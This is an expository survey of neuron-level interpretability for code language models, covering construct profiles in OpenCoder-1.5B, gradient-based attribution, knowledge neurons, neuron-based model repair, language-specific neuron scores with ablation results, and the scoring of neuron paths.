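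Each construct has eight cores, which are the shapes it can take. For a `for` loop, the core determines what the loop runs over and what kind of body it has. The generator places each core in 90 settings, which combine five vocabularies, three scopes (module, function and method), three amounts of surrounding code and two draws of names. This gives 720 prompts for set A. Set B also has 720, and the generator draws both sets twice.

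OpenCoder's developers did not release its training data, so Wilam took the rates for names and other factors from 253,398 public Python files. The rates for scope did not come from these files, because set A has equal numbers of prompts in each of the three scopes.

The prompts are valid Python, but they don't look much like code anyone would write. One contains the line `for threading_list in ParseNolintSuppressions_store.ParseNolintSuppressions:`. The generator takes names from real files and combines them without regard to meaning. Wilam hasn't compared profiles from generated prompts with profiles from real code.

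### Two batteries and a noise unit

Wilam calls a full collection of prompts a battery. The two batteries have the same cores but different surroundings, and each gives its own profile. The distance between the two profiles is the noise unit:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the profiles. Identical profiles have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones have a distance of about 1.41. The median cosine over the 188 constructs was 0.986, which gives d = √0.028, or about 0.17. If a change to the prompts lowered the cosine with the original profile to 0.90, the distance would be 0.45, or about 2.7 noise units.

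Carrier sets can be compared in the same way. The sets from the two batteries typically share 84% of their neurons, while two random sets would share 5%. Wilam treats the 84% overlap as a ceiling for other comparisons.

In an untrained copy of OpenCoder with random weights, the profiles from the two batteries still had a cosine of about 0.71, and the carrier sets had an overlap of 0.28. The prompts and the architecture are therefore enough to produce a partly repeatable profile, so high agreement between batteries doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Training does make the profile vector much longer. Its length was about 6 in the untrained model and between 49 and 69 in the trained ones.

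The noise unit also can't reflect how much the profile would change with eight different cores, because both batteries use the same eight. Wilam found the unit too small for confidence intervals, and instead resamples the cores with replacement and recalculates the result each time.

A distance in noise units shows how clearly a change stands out from the noise, which depends on the number of prompts. Averages over more prompts vary less, so a larger battery would have a smaller noise unit, and the same change would equal more units.

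### What the checks found

Wilam ran nine checks on OpenCoder-1.5B at the end of its main training run. Some need activations for individual prompts, which were available for only 31 constructs.

| Check | Constructs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two batteries agree? | 188 | median cosine 0.986 |
| How many prompts give a stable profile? | 31 | median 56 of 720 |
| Do longer prompts change it? | 31 | median 2.4% of neurons affected, but 49% for `for` and 55% for `with` |
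| Do different proportions of the factors change it? | 188 | median shift of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the confidence intervals wide enough? | 188 | too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Do sets A and B have the same companion constructs? | 8 | no, for all eight |
| Does a profile remain with shuffled A and B labels? | 31 | real profile a median 10.7 times larger than the null |
| Do two halves of one set give a profile? | 31 | real profile a median 12.8 times larger than the null |
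| Does the minimum allowed spread matter? | 188 | median shift of 0.004 noise units |

In the two comparisons near the end of the table, the null is the 95th percentile of the profile sizes that arise without a real contrast. For the first comparison, Wilam shuffled the labels so that A and B each contained a mix of both uses of the token. All 31 constructs passed both tests by a factor of at least six. This is good evidence that the profiles reflect a real difference between the two sets of prompts.

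These are also the only checks a model can fail. The other seven only restrict how researchers may use the results, including the ones with the worst outcomes.

One of those concerned the proportions of different kinds of prompt. Suppose a neuron's entry is 3 at module level and 1 inside functions. The average is 2 with equal numbers of each, but 1.2 with 10% at module level and 90% in functions. When Wilam changed the proportions of the logged factors, the profile moved by a median of 2.34 noise units, and only four of the 188 constructs stayed within one unit. The median cosine with the original profile was 0.91, so the profiles remained similar overall. But each profile describes a construct in a particular mixture of code, and the check has so far used only a designed alternative mixture, not a natural one.

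Companion constructs are the other constructs that appear near the target, such as an `if` inside a loop. They should be equally common in sets A and B, because otherwise the difference in activation between the sets includes a response to the companions. Wilam allowed a difference of at most 0.15 in the share of prompts containing any one companion. The largest differences for the eight compound statements, including `for`, `if`, `while` and `with`, all exceeded this limit, ranging from 0.19 to 0.68.

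Giving some prompts in set B more weight corrected this afterwards for two of them, `for` and `with`. The correction moved the `for` profile by 2.95 noise units and the `with` profile by 5.50. The carrier set for `for` stayed the same to within the noise. The old and new carrier sets for `with` overlapped by 0.77, whereas noise alone would have left an overlap of at least 0.92. Some of the neurons in the uncorrected `with` profile are therefore probably there because of the companions of `with`.

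The sensitivity to length comes partly from the 20 kinds of position. Extra code before a loop moves the loop into a later part of the prompt, where the calculation uses a different σ₀. When the kind of position was held fixed, the share of length-sensitive neurons fell from 49% to 31% for `for` and from 55% to 40% for `with`.

Wilam also repeated the calculation with coarser baselines, which distinguish fewer than 20 kinds of position. Depending on the baseline, the resulting carrier sets had a median overlap of 0.73 to 0.87 with the original ones, and the overlap was below the ceiling for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs. For those constructs, changing the baseline altered the carrier set more than redrawing the prompts did. The data don't establish 20 as the right number of kinds. Comparing two carrier sets is safer than making a claim about one neuron, as long as both sets use the same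 baseline.

### One token in two roles

Tokenization makes it unclear whether the model's neurons respond to a keyword like `for` as a token or to its syntactic role, and the profile can address this ambiguity. If they responded to the token, the loop and the comprehension would have similar carrier sets. If they responded to the role, an indented `for` and an unindented one would have similar sets, even though they are separate vocabulary entries.

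| Comparison | Overlap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| `for` in a loop and in a comprehension | 0.250–0.266 | 0.872 |
| Indented and unindented `for` in a loop | 0.494 | 0.837 |

Neither description fits completely. The loop and the comprehension share about 1,900 of their 7,373 carriers. Chance would give about 370, and two batteries for the same loop share about 6,400. The `if` statement and the conditional expression gave a similar result, with an overlap of 0.266. The indented and unindented tokens for the loop share about half their carriers, or 59% of the ceiling. Across the twelve constructs that have both tokens, the percentage of the ceiling ranged from 44% for `match` to 71% for `try`.

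The design of set B probably lowers the overlap between the loop and the comprehension. Set B for the loop includes comprehensions, and set B for the comprehension includes loops, so the subtraction removes some of any response that the two have in common. Prompts of this kind make up 1.8% of set B overall, but only 18 constructs have them, so they make up nearly a fifth of the set B prompts for those constructs. If a neuron had a response of 1 to both uses of `for` and 0 to the word in a comment, its difference would be about 0.8 for each use. A neuron with a response of 1 to the loop only would have a difference of 1 and rank higher.

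The shared carriers are spread across layers, and the carriers of `for` appear in all 24. They are most common among neurons that belong to many other carrier sets, where their share is up to five times the 5% rate.

Using an earlier threshold method, Wilam also found overlap between equivalent constructs in different languages. Python and Rust iteration shared 34% of their construct-specific units in Qwen and 53% in DeepSeek, while function definitions shared 4% and 15%. These figures are harder to interpret than those for OpenCoder because the study compares them with a fixed 10% cut-off instead of the overlap expected by chance. Two large sets of units can easily share more than 10% by chance.

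### Constructs that share neurons

Wilam also compared the carrier sets of all 14,196 pairs of constructs, grouped the constructs by overlap, and tested whether the groups matched known categories. The score was purity, which is the share of a group's members that belong to the category. Shuffling the labels gave the chance level.

| Category | Constructs | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Exception classes | 69 | 1.00 |
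| Warning classes | 12 | 1.00 |
| Builtin functions | 43 | 0.86 |
| Builtin types | 26 | 0.73 |
| Comprehensions | 4 | 1.00 |

The groups also separated elements of grammar from builtin names. They did not separate statements from expressions or pick out compound statements, and comprehensions were the only grammatical family they recovered. Wilam concludes that shared neurons follow the categories of the inventory more than the grammar. The conclusion held when a single baseline replaced the 20 kinds of position, although comprehensions were no longer significant.

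This result is more likely because the 169 constructs that Wilam compared include 69 exception classes but only 26 elements of grammar. A test on six compound statements is much less likely to find a pattern than one on 69 exceptions. The result for the four comprehensions shows that a test can still find a pattern in a small group if the group's overlap is high enough.

It is also unclear why the exceptions share neurons. An exception's name usually follows `raise` or `except` in executable code, but seldom does in a comment or string. Neurons that respond to those keywords could therefore be in the carrier sets of all 69 classes without representing exceptions as a category.

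The carriers might also respond to running code in general, as opposed to comments and strings, because every construct's profile includes that contrast. This effect is probably not large. If all carrier sets shared many running-code neurons, unrelated constructs would overlap much more than they do. The highest overlaps between grammar elements and builtins were 0.200, for the `del` statement and the builtin `delattr`, and 0.094, for `global` and `globals`.

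The results for OpenCoder don't fit well with the earlier finding in *CSP-Atlas* that builtins are almost entirely token-driven. After the response to the token was subtracted, builtins had profiles as concentrated as those of keywords, with the largest 5% of entries accounting for about 67% of the squared length in both groups. Builtins also passed the test with shuffled labels, and `ord` had the widest margin of all the constructs tested. *CSP-Atlas* used a different model, read the last token of the prompt instead of the construct's own token, and kept only responses common to many contexts. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

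Wilam also reported in *CSP-Atlas* that the six single-line statements shared units because none needs a nested body, which would make the grouping grammatical. The statements formed a single cluster in layer 3 but spread over several clusters in later layers. The grammatical categories that Wilam lists for OpenCoder don't include this group, so the later OpenCoder results neither confirm nor contradict it.

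The evidence for grammatical categories is better in English. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that units for one kind of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, overlapped by 15–23% with units for other kinds of agreement, but by only 6–8% with units for unrelated phenomena. However, they contrasted grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, whereas every prompt in Wilam's sets is valid code. A unit that responds to violations of a rule may not respond to ordinary uses of it. The results could therefore differ because of the contrasts used rather than because code differs from English.

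### Limits of the profile

All the calibrated profiles come from one author, Wilam, working on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the planned replication on a second model has not yet been done. Wilam has released the prompts, code and carrier sets, so other researchers could repeat the analysis, which matters because the pipeline is complicated. In October 2026 Wilam found and fixed an error that had matched activations to the wrong prompts in four of the nine checks. The corrected figures were better, with the typical share of length-sensitive neurons falling from 3.9% to 2.4%.

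The method can only test constructs that someone has named in advance. If a neuron responds to a common programming idiom that isn't in the inventory, it may appear in the carrier sets of several constructs or in none. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, can suggest features nobody thought to look for.

The prompts are also all Python, while OpenCoder's training data included 607 programming languages. A carrier of `for` might respond just as strongly to loops in Java or C, and its profile would not distinguish it from a neuron that responds only to Python. Most prompts are short, with a median of 55 tokens, so we don't know whether the same neurons would stand out in a file of several hundred lines.

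A large entry shows a response to a construct's role but not what effect that response has. Wilam tested the effect of removing carriers for only 16 of the 169 constructs, and also found that the sets were still changing at the end of training.

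## Scoring neurons by their estimated effect on the output

A neuron can respond strongly to an input and still have little effect on what the model predicts. Its writing vector may be short, so even a large activation adds little to the residual stream. The neuron may also raise the scores of all tokens by about the same amount, which leaves their probabilities almost unchanged. Or another neuron may cancel its contribution.

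Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found that activation alone was a poor guide to importance. They gave Llama-7B 3,141 prompts whose answer was a word such as a country or a colour. When they zeroed the ten MLP neurons with the largest activations for each prompt, the average probability of the right answer rose from 21.5% to 22.9%. When they instead zeroed ten neurons chosen by their estimated effect on the answer, the probability fell to 9.2%.

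The most direct way to find a neuron's effect is to remove it and run the model again. Doing this for every neuron in OpenCoder-1.5B would take 147,456 runs per input, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead.

### Activation times gradient

Let L(a) be the model's loss as a function of one neuron's activation a. The gradient dL/da is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. If the loss followed a straight line, this rate would be enough to predict what happens when the activation goes to zero:

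L(0) − L(a) ≈ −a × dL/da

A positive result means that the loss would rise without the neuron, so the neuron helps the prediction, while a negative result means that the neuron makes the prediction worse. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every neuron.

The estimate is only as accurate as the straight-line approximation behind it. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, `:` and `)`, and the correct one is `:`. Without the neuron, both tokens score 0. The table compares two possible neurons in the last layer, ignoring normalisation.

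| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in the colon's score per unit of activation | 0.5 | 4 |
| Probability of the colon with the neuron | 0.731 | 0.9997 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.134 | −0.0013 |
| Estimated rise in loss without the neuron | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| Actual rise in loss without the neuron | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The estimate for neuron A is too low but roughly right. Neuron B raises the colon's score eight times as much, yet its estimate is about a hundred times smaller. With neuron B, the model gives the colon a probability close to 1, so a small change in the activation hardly changes the loss, and the gradient is close to zero. Code has many tokens that a model can predict with near certainty, such as closing brackets, and activation times gradient will tend to underestimate the effect of the neurons that help predict them.

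### Saturation and integrated gradients

Researchers call this problem saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so activation times gradient is also 0. But setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1.

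Their solution, integrated gradients, uses the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the actual value. With a baseline of zero:

IG = x × (the average gradient between 0 and x)

For x = 2, the gradients at four evenly spaced points, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by x gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, so integrated gradients recover the true effect.

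Sundararajan and colleagues prove that when several inputs move from the baseline together, their integrated gradients scores add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. If only one neuron moves, its score is exactly the effect of setting it to zero, which a researcher could measure by running the model once without it. Integrated gradients therefore save computation only when many neurons move at the same time.

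When neurons affect the output jointly, each score is a share of that joint effect, which can reasonably be divided in more than one way. Suppose the output is the smaller of two activations, which are 1 and 3. Removing either neuron reduces the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients give the first neuron a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first activation stays smaller as both are scaled up from zero. Another method from economics gives each neuron 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

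Stretches of the path where the output barely changes can also distort individual scores. If many inputs change together, their positive and negative gradients may cancel in the total but still affect each input's score. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much gradients from these stretches affect the result.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied integrated gradients to single neurons. They wanted to find where BERT, a model that fills in missing words, stores facts such as the capital of Ireland. The procedure for one fact has four steps:

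1. Write several different prompts for it, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. For each prompt, score every MLP neuron by integrating the gradient of the right answer's probability, in 20 steps from zero to the neuron's actual activation.
3. Keep the neurons that score at least 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only those that appear for most of the prompts. The cut-off starts at 70% and moves until the average number of neurons is between two and five.

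The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording or syntax of one prompt. A study of code could instead vary the content of the programs and keep the neurons that respond to their shared syntax.

Dai and colleagues studied 27,738 facts and found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. With neurons chosen by activation alone, either change lowered the probability by less than 2%. Those neurons were almost as active on random text (2.24 on average) as on text that contained the fact (2.47). The knowledge neurons averaged −0.02 on random text and 0.49 on text that contained the fact.

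The 29% drop confirms that the score's estimate works, since the score is meant to estimate how this probability changes when a neuron is set to zero. It doesn't establish that the four neurons store the fact, because they could equally pass on information that the model retrieved elsewhere.

Each score may also be a neuron's share of the joint effect of many neurons. Dai and colleagues' formula changes one neuron's activation at a time, but doing this separately for all 36,864 MLP neurons in BERT would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations for each fact. They report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, so they probably changed many neurons together.

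Later papers disagree about how fixed the link between neurons and knowledge is. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the activity of knowledge neurons to measure whether a model recalls a fact, and assumes that the same neurons serve the fact in every context. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea of one neuron for one piece of knowledge controversial, and assumes that many neurons share many pieces of knowledge, in combinations that can change. Dai and colleagues' results don't fit a strict one-to-one link either, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average.

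### Repairing code models

*Neuron Patching* (2023) brought activation times gradient to code models with a repair method called MINT. When the model predicts the wrong next token, MINT selects high-scoring neurons and changes their weights to make the right token more probable. The tests covered CodeGen-2B, CodeLlama-7B and StarCoder2-3B, with at most five neurons changed per failure.

MINT did better than an adapted version of knowledge neurons on every model and task. The knowledge-neuron version often failed to make a useful change, even with ten times as much data for finding the neurons. However, MINT's developers ran this comparison, and it tests how well each method edits a model as well as how well it finds the right neurons.

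Gu and colleagues later developed STAR, which updates several neurons together and can repair several failures at once. On CoNaLa, a collection of short Python tasks, it raised CodeLlama-7B's exact-match score by 4.0% to 12.4%. It was on average 2.22 times as fast as the previous best method.

A successful repair is weak evidence that the neuron caused the failure. If a neuron's activation is 2, adding (0, 0.5, −0.5) to its writing vector moves the residual stream by (0, 1, −1). Editing almost any other active neuron could produce the same shift, even if that neuron had nothing to do with the wrong token.

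### The PLS score

Yin and colleagues use activation times gradient to look for neurons that matter for one programming language. Their Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score for neuron n and language L is:

PLS(n, L) = the average, over code samples s in L, of |a_n(s)| × |dℒ(s)/da_n(s)|

Here ℒ(s) is the loss summed over all tokens in the sample. The selection has three steps:

1. Keep neurons whose score exceeds a threshold in at least one language.
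2. Assign a neuron to its highest-scoring language if that score is at least 1.5 times the second-highest.
3. Rank the neurons by their highest score and keep the top 1%.

A neuron that scores 0.9 for Python, 0.5 for JavaScript and lower for the other languages passes the second step, because the ratio of its top two scores is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If its JavaScript score were 0.7, the ratio would be 1.29 and the neuron would fail.

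Taking absolute values discards the sign of a neuron's effect. Suppose removing a neuron would raise the loss by 0.4 nats on half the Go samples and lower it by 0.4 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, but its PLS score is 0.4, the same as for a neuron that consistently makes Go predictions better or worse by that amount. This choice is defensible because a neuron with large effects in both directions does matter for Go, but the score can't be used to predict whether removing the neuron will help or harm.

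Scores from different languages aren't on a common scale. Longer samples have larger summed losses and can have larger gradients. Activations may also be larger in one language throughout the model. If these differences doubled every Python score, a neuron with the same role in every language would pass the 1.5-times rule as a Python neuron. Dividing each score by the average score for its language would remove the difference in scale.

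In Llama-3.1-8B, Yin and colleagues assigned 4,656 neurons to Python and 315 to Go. They attribute the imbalance to Python triggering stronger activations, so the counts aren't evidence that the model devotes 15 times as many neurons to Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they assigned 6,110 neurons to Go, more than to any other language except Python.

The ranking also combines neurons from all layers. Gu and colleagues warn that comparing scores between layers may be unfair, because normalisation and nonlinear functions make gradients unstable across layers. They suggest selecting layers first, by disabling each one and measuring the change in loss.

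### Removing the selected neurons

Yin and colleagues set each group of neurons to zero and measured pass@3 on the 164 problems of HumanEval-X. They then did the same with one random group of equal size. The table shows the scores for the language that PLS had assigned the neurons to.

| Model and language | Neurons | Intact model | Without PLS neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
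| Llama, C++ | 2,290 | 47.56% | 6.71% | 31.10% |
| Llama, Java | 1,008 | 49.39% | 27.44% | 51.22% |
| Llama, Python | 4,656 | 46.34% | 7.93% | 37.80% |
| Llama, Go | 315 | 34.76% | 4.27% | 32.93% |
| Llama, JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.85% | 23.17% | 40.24% |
| Qwen, C++ | 1,931 | 79.27% | 40.24% | 73.17% |
| Qwen, Java | 1,809 | 76.83% | 40.24% | 71.95% |
| Qwen, Python | 9,400 | 76.83% | 43.90% | 54.88% |
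| Qwen, Go | 6,110 | 71.34% | 4.27% | 57.98% |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 1,463 | 98.17% | 79.87% | 94.51% |

In all ten rows, the PLS neurons mattered more for their language than the random ones. If PLS were no better than random selection, and the rows were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. Some differences are also large. For example, Llama solved 76 Python problems when intact, 62 without the random neurons and 13 without the PLS neurons.

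PLS did much better here than LAPE. LAPE's C++ neurons lowered Llama's C++ score by only 3.6%, while a slightly smaller group chosen by PLS lowered it by 85.9%. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to PLS's use of the gradient. But PLS also uses the size of the activation, which LAPE ignores, and they don't test a score that uses activation size without the gradient.

Qwen's intact JavaScript score is odd, because the problems are the same in every language and the model solved no more than 79.27% of them in any of the other four. The JavaScript tests may be easier to pass for some reason unrelated to the model's knowledge of the language.

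### How specific the selected neurons are

Removing a language-specific group of neurons should harm the model's performance in that language and leave the others mostly intact. The Go neurons in Llama come closest. Without them, the model solved 7 Go problems instead of 57, while its Java score stayed the same, its Python score fell by 3.9% and its JavaScript score rose by 7.5%. Its C++ score fell by 19.2%, compared with 10.3% when random neurons were removed. The Go neurons in Qwen were similarly selective. Removing them lowered scores in the other languages by 4.6% to 13.5%, less in each case than removing random neurons did.

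The collapse in Go could come from one repeated mistake that makes nearly every program fail, because Go's compiler rejects a program with an unused variable or import. The models may therefore not have lost most of their knowledge of the language. Measuring the loss on Go code, or sorting the failed programs by type of error, would help to show whether they did.

In contrast, the Python neurons in Llama were not specific to Python as a group, although Python depends on them heavily. Removing them cut the JavaScript score from 40.85% to 9.15%, almost as large a relative drop as in Python. This hurt JavaScript more than removing the neurons assigned to JavaScript did. Scores for C++, Java and Go also fell by 23% to 39%. These drops occurred even though every neuron in the group had passed the 1.5-times rule, which means that its estimated effect on JavaScript was at most two thirds of its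 estimated effect on Python.

In Qwen, removing the Python neurons lowered the JavaScript score by only 1.2%. But the evidence that these neurons matter for Python is weaker than in Llama, because removing 9,400 random neurons also lowered the Python score a lot. The model solved 72 Python problems without the Python neurons and 90 without the random ones.

Yin and colleagues also interpret some of the cross-language effects as signs that the languages are related. Removing the C++ neurons lowered Llama's Java score by 35.8%, while removing the Java neurons lowered its C++ score by 9.0%. This asymmetry doesn't seem to come from group size alone, because it also appears in Qwen, where the two groups are almost the same size and the Java and C++ scores fell by 23.8% and 6.2%. In Llama, the C++ group is more than twice as large as the Java group, which could explain the difference there.

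There are too few random controls to estimate how large an effect chance can produce. In Llama, removing 2,290 random neurons lowered scores by an average of 27.8% across the five languages, while removing 4,656 lowered them by 15.9%. The smaller group did more harm in other languages as well as JavaScript. It may have included a few very influential neurons by chance.

Such neurons seem to exist, since PLS classed 12,087 of Llama's neurons as language-agnostic and removing them reduced every score to zero. A random group of 2,290 neurons would contain about 20 of them on average, but some groups would contain more, or more important ones. Removing 12,087 random neurons, less than 1% of the total, also cut the scores by 54% to 77%.

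A stronger control would use at least 20 random groups of each size, drawn from the same layers and modules as the PLS neurons. With 20 groups, the PLS group would have a 1 in 21 probability of doing more harm than all of them by chance. Ideally, the random groups would also have similar activation sizes, because PLS favours neurons with large activations.

Comparing the PLS groups with each other gives some of the missing evidence, because they all consist of high-scoring neurons and are therefore a fairer control than random ones. Llama's Python score fell by 82.9% without the Python neurons, but by no more than 3.9% without the C++, Java or Go neurons. The Python group is larger than the others, but a random group of the same size lowered the score by only 18.4%. This suggests that the Python neurons matter for Python in ways that other high-scoring neurons don't, although many of them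 also matter for JavaScript.

### Fine-tuning only the selected neurons

Yin and colleagues also used the neurons to decide which weights to train. They compared this with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its layers. After training on Python, Llama's pass@3 on the MCEval benchmark rose from 36% to 46% with the selected neurons and to 42% with LoRA. For JavaScript, LoRA did better, reaching 52% compared with 44% for the selected neurons. In the languages not trained on, performance fell by an average of 2.6% with the selected neurons and 7.0% with LoRA.

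All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 problems per language. The advantage on Python may therefore be two problems. The selected neurons also had fewer trainable weights, between 0.03% and 0.48% of the model compared with 0.53% for LoRA, and changing less of the model could by itself reduce forgetting. Training an equal number of random neurons would show whether the PLS selection makes a difference.

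It is also unclear exactly which weights they trained. They describe training the modules that contain the selected neurons, but a single gate matrix holds about 0.7% of this model's weights, which is more than any share they report training. The reported shares fit much better with training about 8,200 weights per selected neuron, or two vectors of 4,096 numbers.

### The change in a token's log-probability

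A researcher who wants to know which neurons support one particular token can avoid gradients altogether. Yu and Ananiadou take the residual stream h just before a neuron's contribution, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and read off the probability of token w. Then they add the contribution of that neuron alone and repeat the calculation:

importance = ln p(w | h + a × w_out) − ln p(w | h)

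They explain the advantage over vocabulary projection with an example of four tokens whose scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these scores raises the first token's probability from 0.03 to 0.20, an importance of about 1.8 nats. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has twice as large a projection onto the first token but the same effect, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Unlike PLS, the measure also keeps its sign, so a neuron that lowers the token's probability has negative importance.

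Yu and Ananiadou compared eight scores. They used each score to choose ten MLP neurons per prompt, set those neurons to zero, and measured the probability of the right answer.

| Score used to choose the neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
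| Activation size divided by the token's rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 divided by the token's rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the writing vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation size times that length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The rank here is the token's place in the neuron's vocabulary projection. The scores that found neurons that mattered were exactly those that take the answer token into account. The best three differ little, so the choice of formula seems less important than including the token. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that they didn't compare their score with gradient-based methods, and they tested factual prompts, not code.

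The highest-scoring neurons also varied from prompt to prompt. In Llama, only about 14% of the 300 highest-scoring neurons appeared in that group for more than half the prompts about the same type of knowledge. Someone looking for neurons that promote the colon after a loop header would therefore need to score neurons on many programs and keep those that repeatedly score highly.

### Scoring neurons for a concept

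In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) try to avoid scoring every example separately. They represent a concept by averaging the model's last-layer vectors over all tokens in 2,000 example sentences. They feed this average into the model as if it were a token embedding, remove one neuron at a time, and add up the absolute changes in log-probability over a list of words related to the concept. The number of runs therefore depends on the number of neurons but not on the number of examples.

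Their model was GPT-2 large, and one of their concepts was hate speech. They removed the ten highest-scoring neurons and measured the probability the model gave to the last word of each of ten hateful sentences. The average fell to about 0.000005, compared with 0.1 when they removed neurons chosen by Yu and Ananiadou's method.

These results don't show that the neurons represent hate. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a random guess would give the right token a probability of 0.00002. The edited model gave it a lower probability than that on all ten sentences, as one would expect if removing the neurons had damaged its predictions in general. The results include no ordinary sentences that could rule this out. The large advantage over Yu and Ananiadou's method may also come from one sentence, because the reported averages are consistent with that method leaving one prediction intact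 and ruining the other nine.

The experiment on gender is more convincing. Kavuri and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on masculine words minus their effect on feminine words, or the reverse. Removing eleven "male" neurons lowered the model's accuracy on men's biographies from 98% to 5% and raised it on women's biographies from 95% to 99%. Removing "female" neurons had the opposite effect. The model could still do half of the task, so the neurons selectively affected the choice between masculine and feminine words. A similar score could contrast the keywords of two programming languages, but Kavuri and colleagues didn't test code.

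### Neurons that act through other neurons

Reading probabilities directly from the residual stream leaves out how later layers use a neuron's contribution. Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score therefore mostly finds neurons in the second half of the model (layers 17 to 31 in Llama-7B). They call these value neurons because the neurons promote the answer directly.

The paper calls the earlier neurons that activate value neurons "query neurons". It finds them by taking the dot product of an earlier neuron's contribution and a value neuron's reading vector. A large result means the earlier neuron pushes the stream in a direction that the later one detects. Removing the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons in the shallow layers lowered the probability of the right answer by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons.

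Most query neurons had no readable vocabulary projection, and a score based only on direct effects would miss them. In a code model, a neuron in layer 3 that detects the start of a loop might have no direct effect on the colon's score, but the neuron in layer 20 that promotes the colon might depend on the layer 3 neuron.

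## Tracing paths of neurons through the layers

A neuron that acts by activating a later neuron is part of a chain called a neuron path. A path usually has at least one neuron per layer, and researchers score all its neurons together. A circuit is a network of neurons or other components in which many paths can branch and meet.

### Neurons that matter only together

Suppose neuron A is active on the token `for`, neuron B is active at the start of a statement, and a later neuron responds only to loops. It could do this by computing max(0, A + B − 1). If active neurons output 1 and inactive ones output 0, the later neuron is active only when both A and B are, like a logical AND. The table compares this with two other ways of combining A and B.

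| Later neuron computes | Both active | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: max(0, A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR: min(1, A + B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the AND, switching on either neuron while the other is off has no effect, so a score based on that test misses both. Removing one neuron at a time from the intact model finds them, but each gets a score of 1, the same as in the second row, where the neurons work independently. Only removing both together distinguishes the two cases, because the output falls by 1 for the AND and by 2 for the sum. In the third row, each neuron backs up the other, so removing them one at a time misses both.

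Testing all combinations of neurons is impractical. OpenCoder-1.5B's 147,456 neurons form about 10.9 billion pairs, and a path with one neuron per layer would contain 24 neurons.

### A joint score for a path

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, proposed a joint attribution score (JAS) for whole paths. All their evidence comes from image classifiers, which are transformers that read an image as a sequence of patches. They scale all the activations on a path up from zero together, in 20 steps, and at each step compute the gradients of the correct class's probability. The printed formula is equivalent to:

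JAS = (sum of the path's activations) × (sum of its gradients, averaged over the steps)

Integrated gradients multiply each neuron's activation only by its own average gradient. The joint score also uses the other neurons' gradients, so it doesn't equal the total change in the output.

Suppose a path already contains neuron P, with an activation of 3 and a constant gradient of 0.1. The next neuron could be R or S.

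| Path | New neuron's activation | New neuron's gradient | Total change in probability | JAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 |
| P and S | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

The joint score ranks S higher, although S is inactive and removing it would change nothing. Both scores also exceed 1, the largest possible change in a probability. In the experiments, the largest model's average score did too, at 1.0086.

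Khakzar and colleagues reported in 2021 that pathways selected in image models can include neurons that were inactive on the original input. Such a pathway may reproduce the model's output without being the one the model used.

The formula could also cause a problem in gated code models, where strong activations can be positive or negative. Two neurons with activations of 2 and −2 would have a joint score of zero, whatever their gradients.

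The score also doesn't measure whether one neuron on the path activates the next. The calculation sets every selected activation directly, so if P works by activating R, that effect isn't counted in P's gradient. An earlier method, which Wang and colleagues call Influence Pattern and use as a baseline, does measure these links by multiplying the gradients from each neuron to the next.

### Searching layer by layer

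A 12-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer has about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible paths. Wang and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step and never revises it:

1. Score every neuron in the first layer on its own and keep the best.
2. Score every neuron in the next layer jointly with those already on the path, and add the one that gives the highest score.
3. Repeat until the last layer.

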